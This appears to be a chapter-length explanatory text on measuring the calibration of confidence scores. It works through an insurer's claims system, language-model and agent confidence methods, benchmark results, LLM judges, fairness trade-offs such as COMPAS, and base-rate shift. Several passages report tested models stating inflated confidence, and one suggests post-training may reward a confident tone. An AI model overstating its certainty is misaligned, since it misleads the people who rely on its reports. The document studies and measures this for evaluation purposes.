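| 0.86, 0.70, 0.55 | 0 | 0.1727 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the best of the four, but it has the same ECE and intercept as a system that gives everything the same score, and the same AUROC as a system that is almost certain of every proposal. The slope distinguishes it here, although scores that are all too high can also have a slope of 1. The slope cannot be calculated for constant scores, and for the third row it is above 1, which on its own would suggest scores that are too cautious. The Brier score ranks all four sensibly, but a reviewer who saw only 0.1775 could not tell whether the problem was inflated scores, poor ranking or hard claims.

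Each measure suits a different question. The reliability diagram shows where the scores are wrong and in which direction, and ECE or SmoothECE gives the average size of the error. The intercept and slope show whether shifting all the scores up or down would correct the error, or whether the scores also need to move closer together or further apart. The Brier score is good for choosing between two systems tested on the same claims. AUROC shows whether the scores can sensibly order a review queue, and the accuracy-rejection curve shows how much checking is needed to reach a given accuracy. Confidence intervals show which of these findings might be due to chance.

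Van Calster and colleagues compared 32 measures for medical models in 2024, and they too recommend more than a single number. They consider four things essential: AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predictions for people with and without the condition, and a measure of whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm. The last requires knowing how serious each kind of error is, which no measure of calibration includes.

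If the insurer settles every claim with a score of at least 0.95 without a check, 500 of the proposals go unchecked. Their scores imply 25 errors, but the test found 70. The ECE of 0.06 averages this group with 500 proposals that a handler would have checked anyway, so a review that recorded only the ECE would understate the error in the group that goes unchecked.

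## Getting a confidence score from a language model or an agent

Measuring calibration requires a confidence score for each output. A conventional predictive model calculates one in normal operation, but a language model produces text, so its developers have to choose how to get a score. Suppose the insurer's claims system uses a language model to read each file and write the recommendation. The developers could use the model's internal probabilities, prompt the model to state its confidence, run it several times and compare the answers, or look for signs of doubt in the text.

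These methods can give different scores for the same claim. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, and that the reverse also happens. A calibration result therefore applies only to the kind of score the reviewers tested.

### Token and sequence probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the claims system has to answer "pay" or "decline", and the model gives "decline" a probability of 0.90, the developers can use 0.90 as the confidence score.

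The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 have a sequence probability of 0.684. Long answers get low values even when each token is likely, since thirty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.21. Developers often correct for length by taking the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of tokens, which gives 0.88 for the first answer and 0.95 for the second. The result is an average probability per token, which may not match the chance that the answer is correct.

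Sequence probability measures how likely the model was to write an exact sequence of words. Suppose the model gives "Decline the claim" a probability of 0.40, "Refuse the claim" 0.35 and "Pay the claim" 0.25. No sentence scores above 0.40, although the two that turn the claim down have a combined probability of 0.75.

This method needs access to token probabilities, which commercial services often restrict. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could get probabilities for only the five most likely tokens from GPT-4o, and no usable probabilities from DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3. They also had a problem with models that reason before answering. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it is almost certain to give C as its final answer, however poor the reasoning was. This may have affected Yorke's step-by-step set-up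 too. For GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and, in most cases, slightly worse calibrated.

### Verbalized confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. ConfidenceBench, the test that ffrench-Constant and colleagues built, adds an instruction to each question asking for the probability that the answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. In the instruction, 50 is defined as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options. Reviewers need only the model's text, so they can use this method on almost any product that accepts instructions, and it uses only a few extra tokens.

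The number a model writes when asked for its confidence may depend on the wording of the request as well as on the chance of being right. The numbers are also coarse. On one of Michael and colleagues' question sets, 91% of the scores from chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If all of a system's high scores are 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, the insurer has only a few decision thresholds to choose from, and raising the threshold by one step may send hundreds more claims to the handlers.

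A variant called P(True) combines the first two methods. Developers ask the model whether its answer is right and use the probability of the token "yes" as the score. This avoids round numbers but again requires access to token probabilities.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Most language models choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the insurer runs its system ten times on one claim and gets seven proposals to decline and three to pay, it can use the majority's share, 0.7, as the confidence score. This method needs only the model's text output, but it takes ten runs instead of one. The score measures how consistent the answers are, so a model that reaches the wrong decision by misreading an exclusion clause the same way every time will still get a score of 1.

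When the answers are free text, someone also has to decide which ones agree. Suppose all ten runs decline the claim, but four say the leak was gradual, three say the damage built up over months, and three say the policy had lapsed. Compared word for word, these are three reasons, and the most common has a share of only 0.4. The first two mean the same thing, so grouping by meaning leaves two reasons, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3.

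Semantic entropy measures the spread of answers across these groups as −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share. It is zero when every answer has the same meaning. Here, grouping lowers the entropy from 1.09 to 0.61. Entropy is not a probability, so the developers have to convert it into one, using cases with known outcomes, before anyone can test its calibration.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recommend grouping by meaning whenever correctness depends on meaning, but warn that this is harder with actions. Two differently worded emails to a customer may have the same effect, while two bank transfers that differ by one digit do not.

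Using more runs does not guarantee a better confidence score. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten measures of agreement across eight runs with the confidence a model stated at the end of a single run. The models answered difficult questions by searching the web. For both models in the comparison, stated confidence was better than all ten measures at ranking correct answers above wrong ones on two of the three question sets. On the third, a set of expert-level exam questions, several agreement measures did better than stated confidence.

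### Hedging and refusal

A model can also express doubt without a number, by writing "probably", asking for more information or declining to answer. Reviewers can see this from the text alone, and so can customers. But these behaviours can have causes other than doubt. On ConfidenceBench, most refusals were on questions about the exact words of well-known books, and most of those were refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

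Reviewers have to decide how to score refusals in a calibration test. If a system refuses 100 of 1,000 claims, mostly hard ones, leaving them out makes it look better than a system that attempted them all. ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoided this by replacing each refusal with a random answer and a confidence of 25%. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 answers such as "maybe" because the plan they had published in advance had no rule for scoring them. The insurer could count each refusal as a referral to a handler and report the number of referrals next to the system's calibration on the remaining claims.

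### One answer or many attempts

When a model can give different answers to the same question, its confidence can mean either the probability that a particular answer is correct or the probability that a new answer to that question would be correct. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* uses the term "capability calibration" for agreement between a model's confidence score and the second probability.

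Suppose the claims system is right on 70 of 100 attempts at the same claim. A score of 0.7 is then an accurate estimate of its capability on that claim. It is much less useful as a score for one particular proposal, because it is the same for the 70 correct proposals and the 30 wrong ones. A checker who could read a wrong proposal and spot the mistake would give it a score close to 0.

The two kinds of error are linked by the same algebra as the parts of the Brier score. If *s* is the score and *μ* is the share of attempts that succeed, the expected squared error against a single answer is

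(*s* − *μ*)² + *μ*(1 − *μ*)

The first term is the capability error, and the second comes from the randomness of the model's answers. For the claim above, a score of 0.7 has a capability error of zero but an expected squared error of 0.21 against a single answer. A reviewer who tested a capability score on single answers could therefore mistake the model's randomness for a fault in the score.

Agreement among repeated answers measures the model's consistency, which can be higher than its capability. If seven of ten answers are the same and wrong, agreement is 0.7, but the model's capability on that question is at most about 0.3.

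Capability scores are useful before the model has answered, for example in deciding how many attempts to make. If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, although this helps only if someone can recognize the correct answer. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* tested such forecasts on mathematics problems. For the model Qwen3-8B, the researchers used the correctness of one sampled answer as the score. This score predicts that answer's correctness perfectly, but the mean squared error of the resulting forecasts rose from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64. A probe, a small model that reads the language model's internal activations, had a lower error at every number of attempts, including 0.013 for 64.

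Running a probe takes less compute than generating a single token, but it requires access to the model's internals and a training set of questions with known results. Asking the model to state a capability score in words requires neither, but the quality of these scores varied greatly between models. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence was among the best methods on most of the seven datasets. For Qwen3-8B on a set of hard factual questions, it had a Brier score of 0.467, worse than the 0.311 expected from random numbers. Recalibration reduced the Brier score to 0.027, probably in large part by lowering every stated confidence, since small models rarely answer such questions correctly.

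The insurer runs its system once per claim and acts on the result, so it needs a score for that particular answer. If a vendor supplies a score that the system calculates before it answers, the reviewers can still test it against outcomes, but the score is unlikely to reveal a mistake in one answer to an easy claim.

### Tests of recent models

Michael and colleagues published the largest of these tests in May 2026. They asked 11 language models questions from six sets. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. The researchers had registered their plan beforehand, which limited their freedom to pick favourable analyses afterwards.

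Calibration depends strongly on the difficulty of the question, which the average doesn't show. LifeEval, a test designed to isolate this effect, asks a model to guess the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and current age. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Narrowing the range makes the question harder without changing its subject, and the true probability can be calculated from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose too little as the question got easier, so the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long known of the same pattern in people.

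Individual models were also overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Claude Sonnet 4 was 96% confident on average when it assessed ready-made answers, of which 52% were correct. On reading-comprehension questions it was 83% confident and 99% correct. A figure for a model's overconfidence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used, and the insurer needs to test on its own mix of easy and hard claims.

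On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Memory of the life tables may explain part of this difference. A language model that searched the answers for signs of the tables found strong evidence in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. It found such evidence in only one answer from Claude Sonnet 3.7, but that reasoning model still had an ECE of 0.040, less than half that of the best chat model. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

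ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions in three separate runs. The questions were kept private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions involved spatial reasoning, a quarter precise arithmetic and a quarter the exact words of famous texts. The rest were practically unknowable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. The best Brier score was 0.103 and the worst was 0.367. Five models scored worse than the guessing baseline of 0.1875.

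The table shows five of the 15 models. The fourth column gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had given every answer a confidence score equal to its overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with a constant score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
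| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, and they give first place to Claude Opus 4.6. Their main evidence is the Brier score, on which the two models tie to three decimal places. Opus comes first only on the unrounded figures, and the scores varied far more than that from run to run. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it cannot settle a question about calibration alone.

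ECE is better evidence here. Opus did better than Gemini, with an ECE of 0.069 versus 0.086, but the difference of 0.017 is smaller than the standard deviation of Gemini's ECE across the three runs (0.019). The gap is wider on a smoothed version of ECE, where Opus scored 0.059 and Gemini 0.115. Gemini was therefore probably not the best calibrated, but the data do not show which model was, since GPT-5 Standard had a slightly lower ECE than Opus.

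A model can do worse than the guessing baseline of 0.1875 and still give informative confidence scores. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that did worse, but its Brier score of 0.191 is better than the 0.220 it would have had by giving the same confidence for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better with constant confidence. It was also one of Google's newer models in the test, so a later release date doesn't guarantee better calibration.

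Newer models still have this problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each, and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, with an average confidence of 98.5, and 82.9% of them were correct. Fable 5 rated 97 answers at 90 or above, with an average confidence of 94.5, and 94.8% of them were correct. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, the accuracy of Fable 5's answers in that range fell to 88.9%, while their average confidence fell by only one point.

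The three runs used the same questions, but even if GPT-5.6-sol's result is counted as only 41 answers, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 0.69 to 0.91, well below its stated confidence. The automatic grader is a bigger worry because it sometimes marked correct answers as wrong, which made the models look more overconfident than they were.

### The effect of post-training

A base model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that the report documented that training on human feedback made GPT-4's calibration worse.

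One plausible reason for this, suggested by Michael and colleagues, is that training will teach the model to sound confident if the people who rate answers prefer a confident tone. Another, given in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, is that rewards depend only on whether an answer is right. A model that always states 99% then gets the same reward as an equally accurate model that states the probabilities it actually assigns. Subtracting the squared difference between confidence and outcome from the reward would favour the second model, for the same reason that the Brier score is proper.

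The GPT-4 result may not describe current models. It concerned the probabilities of answer tokens, whereas most recent tests use stated confidence, which is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. The commercial models in ConfidenceBench had all gone through post-training, but they erred in different directions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word questions. A proper test would compare the same model before and after post-training, but outsiders can seldom do this because companies rarely release base versions of their commercial models.

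Further training can also improve calibration if the developers aim for it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training a system on the outcomes of its own attempts to buy items in a simulated online shop. Its ECE fell from 0.452 to 0.185 with one type of reward and to 0.146 with another. Only 7.4% of the cases ended in success, so lowering every score would have greatly reduced the ECE. But the AUROC also rose, from 0.518 to 0.728 and 0.795 respectively, and lowering every score could not have done that. An update can move calibration either way, so the insurer should treat a new version of a model as untested.

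### Long answers with many claims

A single score is hard to interpret when an answer contains several statements, some right and some wrong. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* mentions one solution, which is to split the answer into factual claims and score each one. Suppose the insurer's system drafts this letter:

Your policy began on 3 March. It covers escape of water but excludes leaks that have lasted more than 30 days. Your plumber's report says that the pipe had been leaking for six months. We are therefore declining your claim for £1,840.

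The reviewers first divide the letter into statements that someone can check separately against the file. They then get a confidence score for each statement, either by asking the model for one or by having it draft the letter several times and counting how often the same statement appears. Finally, a claims handler marks each statement correct or wrong.

| Statement | Confidence score | Result |
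|---|---|---|
| The policy began on 3 March | 0.98 | Correct |
| It covers escape of water | 0.97 | Correct |
| The claim is for £1,840 | 0.95 | Correct |
| The policy excludes leaks of more than 30 days | 0.80 | Correct |
| The plumber's report gives six months as the length of the leak | 0.90 | Wrong: it gives six days |

The average score is 0.92, and four of the five statements, or 80%, are correct. The Brier score is 0.171, and the one wrong statement accounts for almost all of it. A test on 200 letters like this one would supply 1,000 statements, which the reviewers could group by score. They should compute confidence intervals with the letter as the unit, because errors in the same letter may share a cause.

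The result depends on how the reviewers split the letter into statements. If they also counted the customer's name, address and policy number as three statements, all correct and all scored at 0.99, accuracy would rise to 88% and the gap between average score and accuracy would shrink from 12 points to 7, although the letter would be no better. The method also treats all statements as equally important. In this letter, the incorrect statement decides the case, because a six-day leak is covered. Reviewers can address both problems by choosing in advance which statements matter to the decision and reporting those separately.

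Splitting an answer into statements also doesn't detect what the answer leaves out. A letter that omits an exception in the customer's favour could contain five correct statements and still reach the wrong decision. The decision therefore needs to be scored and checked separately.

### When another model judges correctness

Checking thousands of statements by hand is expensive, so developers often have another language model do it. The judge's mistakes then affect the calibration result. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.90, but only 750 are correct. If a lenient judge accepts every correct answer and 60% of the 250 wrong ones, it will mark 900 answers as correct, and the system will look perfectly calibrated. A strict judge can make a perfectly calibrated system look overconfident. If 900 answers were correct and the judge rejected 90 of them, along with all the wrong ones,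 it would mark only 810 as correct, and the system would look overconfident by nine percentage points.

The way correctness is judged can change a confidence score's measured performance enough to matter. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) tests a method of scoring the individual steps of an agent that carries out tasks on live websites. The method had an ECE of 0.171 and an AUROC of 0.764 when fixed rules determined whether each step was correct, compared with an ECE of 0.199 and an AUROC of 0.667 when a permissive language model did.

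Simple automatic graders also make mistakes. Sánchez's grader could reject "$8.4M" when the expected answer was "$8.4 million". Accepting such equivalents changed 46 results from wrong to correct. When the folder contained irrelevant documents, 72% of the models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80 under the original grading, compared with about 50% under a provisional regrading.

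*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* showed that a judge's own confidence may not reveal its mistakes. Newer models may be more consistent. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that verdicts and stated confidence agreed better in models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro than in earlier models. But both are outputs of the same judge, so they can agree even when the verdict is wrong.

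The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts. If *a* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *r* is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

true share correct = (share the judge accepts − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

For the lenient judge, the correction gives (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.75, which is correct. The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate at every confidence level. If the judge is more lenient towards answers that sound certain, the reviewers need to estimate *a* and *r* separately for high and low scores.

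### Agents that work in steps

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. The insurer's agent might read the claim form, find the policy, calculate the amount and propose a decision. A confidence score can refer to a single step or to the whole run. Even if the scores for steps are well calibrated, the scores for whole runs may not be.

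Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose an agent has two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A score of 0.5 for each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the scores gives 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If instead the second step succeeds only on tails, the step scores are still perfectly calibrated, and the run never succeeds. For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

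*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The correlation is likely to be positive in practice, because one mistake tends to cause others. Multiplying the success rates of the steps then underestimates the chance of a run without mistakes. Lin and colleagues measured this with an agent doing simulated household tasks. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs completed those steps without a mistake.

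When an agent is overconfident at each step, multiplying the step scores can widen the gap between its confidence and its success rate. If each step has a score of 0.95 but succeeds only 80% of the time, the gap is 15 percentage points. Over four independent steps, the product of the scores is 0.81 and the true success rate is 0.41, a gap of 40 points. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer questions in chains of four, the ECE was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for the product over a chain.

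Other ways to combine step scores include taking the last score, the average or the minimum, all of which *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses. For an agent with scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.95, these are 0.95, 0.86 and 0.60, while the product is 0.51. Only a comparison with the outcomes of complete runs can show which of the four, if any, is calibrated. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead proposes learning a single score from the record of the whole run, but this requires token probabilities, which an outside vendor may not provide.

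Developers can also ask the agent at each step how likely it is to succeed at the overall task. Lin and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-32B on 300 questions that required looking up several facts. At the first step, its average forecast was 0.49, and 66% of the runs succeeded. Only 15 runs reached the sixth step, the last one allowed. Their average forecast at that step was still about 0.45, but only 13% of them succeeded, so the agent had not lowered its forecast nearly enough for the runs that were going badly.

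The ECE over all steps was 0.125, which hides underconfidence at the start of runs and overconfidence at the end. Recalibrating all the forecasts with a single curve reduced the ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, so reviewers should compare forecasts with outcomes separately for early and late steps. The 954 forecasts in this test came from only 300 runs, and all the forecasts in a run share one outcome, so the confidence intervals have to treat the run as the unit of analysis.

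Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, answered 72% of the same questions correctly, but its ECE was about twice as high, at 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, by 25 points early in the run and 61 points late in the run, although the late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. Two smaller models also became much more overconfident towards the end of the household tasks, which could take up to 50 steps.

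Forecasts made partway through a run may not even rank the runs well. Li and colleagues tested five models on web-search and exam questions, and halfway through a run no measure of confidence had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.85. They attribute the difference to agents changing direction, since an agent that is 70% confident in one line of search may abandon it a few steps later. Restarting a finished run when its final confidence was low worked better than stepping in halfway. The insurer could likewise let its agent finish a proposal and use the final score to decide whether a handler should check it, provided that no earlier step, such as a payment, is hard to reverse.

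The quality of that final score can greatly affect staffing. In *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 16 agent systems audited patient records in 750 cases, giving a verdict and a stated confidence each time. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching 76% accuracy required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts but 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. This difference probably reflects discrimination more than calibration, because the method chooses its review policy from cases with known outcomes and then tests it on new ones. For an insurer with 100,000 claims a year, the same difference would mean 9,600 more claims for handlers to check.

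## What a good calibration result does not establish

Of the 500 proposals that the claims system scored at 0.95, only 430 were correct. The vendor could adjust for this by lowering scores of 0.95 to 0.86 and scores of 0.75 to 0.70. The ECE on the same 1,000 claims would then be zero, and the reviewers could report perfect calibration. But the insurer needs to rely on the scores of next year's claims, and a result on past claims supports that only if the average accuracy at each score holds for each kind of claim and customer, future claims resemble the tested ones, the recorded outcome is the one that matters, and handlers read the scores correctly.

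### Averages over different kinds of claim

Suppose the insurer plans to use the system for both motor and household insurance, and the 500 top-scoring proposals divide evenly between the two.

| Type of claim | Proposals | Correct | Share correct | 0.95 minus share | 0.86 minus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 250 | 240 | 0.96 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Household | 250 | 190 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
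| Both | 500 | 430 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0 |

The corrected score is ten points too low for motor claims and ten points too high for household claims, and the two errors cancel in the average. The original 0.95 was almost right for motor claims.

A check costs the insurer £20 and an undetected error costs £400, so the decision threshold is 0.95. With the corrected overall score of 0.86, handlers would check all 500 claims, for £10,000. With separate scores of 0.96 for motor claims and 0.76 for household claims, they would check only the household claims, for £5,000, and the ten motor errors would cost £4,000. The overall correction therefore costs £1,000 more than separate scores, but far less than the uncorrected score, which would let through 70 errors costing £28,000. If errors were cheaper and the decision threshold were 0.85, every household claim would go through unchecked under the corrected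 score, and 24% of those proposals are wrong.

The average also depends on the mix of claims. If household claims make up 80% of next year's top-scoring proposals, the share that are correct falls to 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.80, even though the system handles each kind of claim as before. The same applies to language models, whose calibration varied by subject in tests by Michael and colleagues.

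The reviewers can test each type of claim separately, but the groups soon become too small for precise estimates. The 95% interval for accuracy on the household claims is about 0.70 to 0.81, which rules out 0.86. For the motor claims it is about 0.93 to 0.98, so the reviewers can't be sure that the error rate is below 5%. If they divided the household claims into ten causes of damage, with 25 claims each, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way. They also can't test categories that they don't think of or that the files don't record.

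### Groups of people

Such differences are more serious between groups of people. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration within groups to mean that, among the people in each group with a given score, the share to whom the event happens should equal the score. Without it, anyone using the scores has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

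A language model's confidence can fail this test even when its accuracy doesn't vary. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as people of different races, genders and ages. The models' stated confidence shifted in stereotyped ways, while their accuracy stayed the same. The researchers assigned these identities to the models, not to customers, so the result is only indirect evidence that an age or a name on a claim form would shift a score. The insurer could easily check this by changing those details on some test claims.

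Scores can pass the test and still have very unevenly distributed errors. Suppose the insurer assigns only two dispute probabilities and sends every claim scored 0.60 to a senior handler, which delays payment.

| | Younger customers | Older customers |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.60 | 400, of whom 240 dispute | 100, of whom 60 dispute |
| Scored 0.10 | 600, of whom 60 dispute | 900, of whom 90 dispute |
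| Base rate | 30% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 160 of 700, or 23% | 40 of 850, or 5% |
| False negative rate | 60 of 300, or 20% | 90 of 150, or 60% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the event whom the insurer flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the event whom it does not flag. Both scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. Yet among customers who would not have disputed anything, the delay affects 23% of the younger ones and 5% of the older ones.

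Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that arithmetic forces a difference of this kind. Let *p* be a group's base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people to whom the event happens. Correct flags make up a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. False alarms make up (1 − *p*)FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. The ratio of false alarms to correct flags must be (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

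FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the younger customers this gives 0.30/0.70 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.80 = 0.23. Two groups with the same predictive value but different base rates cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates, unless the flags are never wrong.

Kleinberg and his co-authors prove a similar result for the scores themselves, with no threshold. In addition to calibration within groups, they require that people to whom the event happens have the same average score, *y*, in both groups, and that people to whom it doesn't happen also have the same average score, *x*, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction. Even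 approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to scores from any source, including human judges.

#### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and treated any score above 4 as a prediction of higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool made very different mistakes about the two groups, to the disadvantage of black defendants.

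Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score predicted reoffending about equally well in both groups. ProPublica's own table supports this, since 63% of higher-risk black defendants and 59% of higher-risk white defendants reoffended. Other critics of ProPublica argued that calibration was the right test of bias and that COMPAS passed it.

Both sides' figures were compatible. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal predictive values had to produce unequal error rates. To give both groups the false positive rate of white defendants while keeping predictive values equal, the tool would have had to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. She did not take this as a defence of COMPAS. If a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates lead to unequal penalties for people who would not have reoffended. Even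 after she adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a higher-risk score were 1.72 times as high for a black defendant who did not reoffend as for a white one. She suggests that letting the predictive values differ may sometimes be better.

"Calibrated" was a weaker claim in this dispute than it is for a confidence score. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so it meant only that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. A tool that overstated everyone's risk equally would still meet this standard. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's dataset had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the mistake affected Northpointe's evidence more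 than ProPublica's.

The insurer's reviewers should report calibration and error rates for each group, since calibration alone would not reveal the unequal delays. The approver still has to judge which inequality is worse. Comparing ECE across groups can also mislead when one group is much smaller, because chance alone gives small samples a higher ECE. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) calls such biases especially problematic in fairness work, which routinely compares groups of different sizes.

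### A change in the base rate

The true base rate can also change between the review and live use, or differ between the vendor's customers and the insurer's. Suppose a vendor built and tested its dispute model on claims of which 20% led to a dispute, but only 5% of the insurer's claims do. The vendor could easily have reached 20% by adding disputed claims, because disputes are rare and a test needs a few hundred of them.

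Suppose too that nothing else differs, so the insurer's disputed claims resemble the vendor's disputed claims, and its undisputed claims resemble the vendor's undisputed claims. Of 2,000 claims in the vendor's test, 400 led to a dispute and 1,600 did not. The model gave a score of 0.50 to 80 claims from each group, which is 20% of the disputed claims and 5% of the undisputed ones. Half of these 160 claims led to a dispute, so the score was perfectly calibrated. Of 2,000 claims at the insurer, 100 lead to a dispute and 1,900 do not. The same percentages give 20 disputed and 95 undisputed claims with a score of 0.50, so only 20 of the 115, or 17%, lead to a dispute.

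The same calculation works for any score if one uses odds. Claims that score 0.50 are four times as common among disputed claims as among undisputed ones (20% against 5%), and this ratio does not depend on the base rate. Multiplying it by the odds of a dispute in general gives the odds for a claim with that score. At a base rate of 20%, the general odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is a probability of 0.50. At 5%, they are 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, and 0.053 × 4 = 0.21. Odds of 0.21 are a probability of 0.21/1.21, or 0.17. For any score, therefore,

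new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Here the last factor is 0.053/0.25, or 0.21. A score of 0.90 should become 0.65, and a score of 0.10 should become 0.02. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC does too. A vendor could truthfully report that the model ranks the insurer's claims as well as the vendor's test claims, even though every probability is too high.

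The insurer can detect this by comparing the average score with the dispute rate on its own recent claims, and it can use the formula to correct the scores. But the formula works only if nothing else has changed. If disputes fell because the insurer now explains its refusals better, the remaining disputes may be of a different kind. The ratio of four would then also be wrong, and the insurer would need new outcomes to measure the error.

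### A deployed model in several hospitals

A model's performance can change a lot in practice. Epic, a company that sells software for patient records, offers a widely used hospital model that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside tests of the first version gave AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic then released a second version that each health system trains on its own records.

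Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at Mass General Brigham hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They had trained it on about 250,000 visits to these hospitals from 2023. In 2024 it scored patients during another 198,494 visits, with an AUROC of 0.89. Staff did not see the scores.

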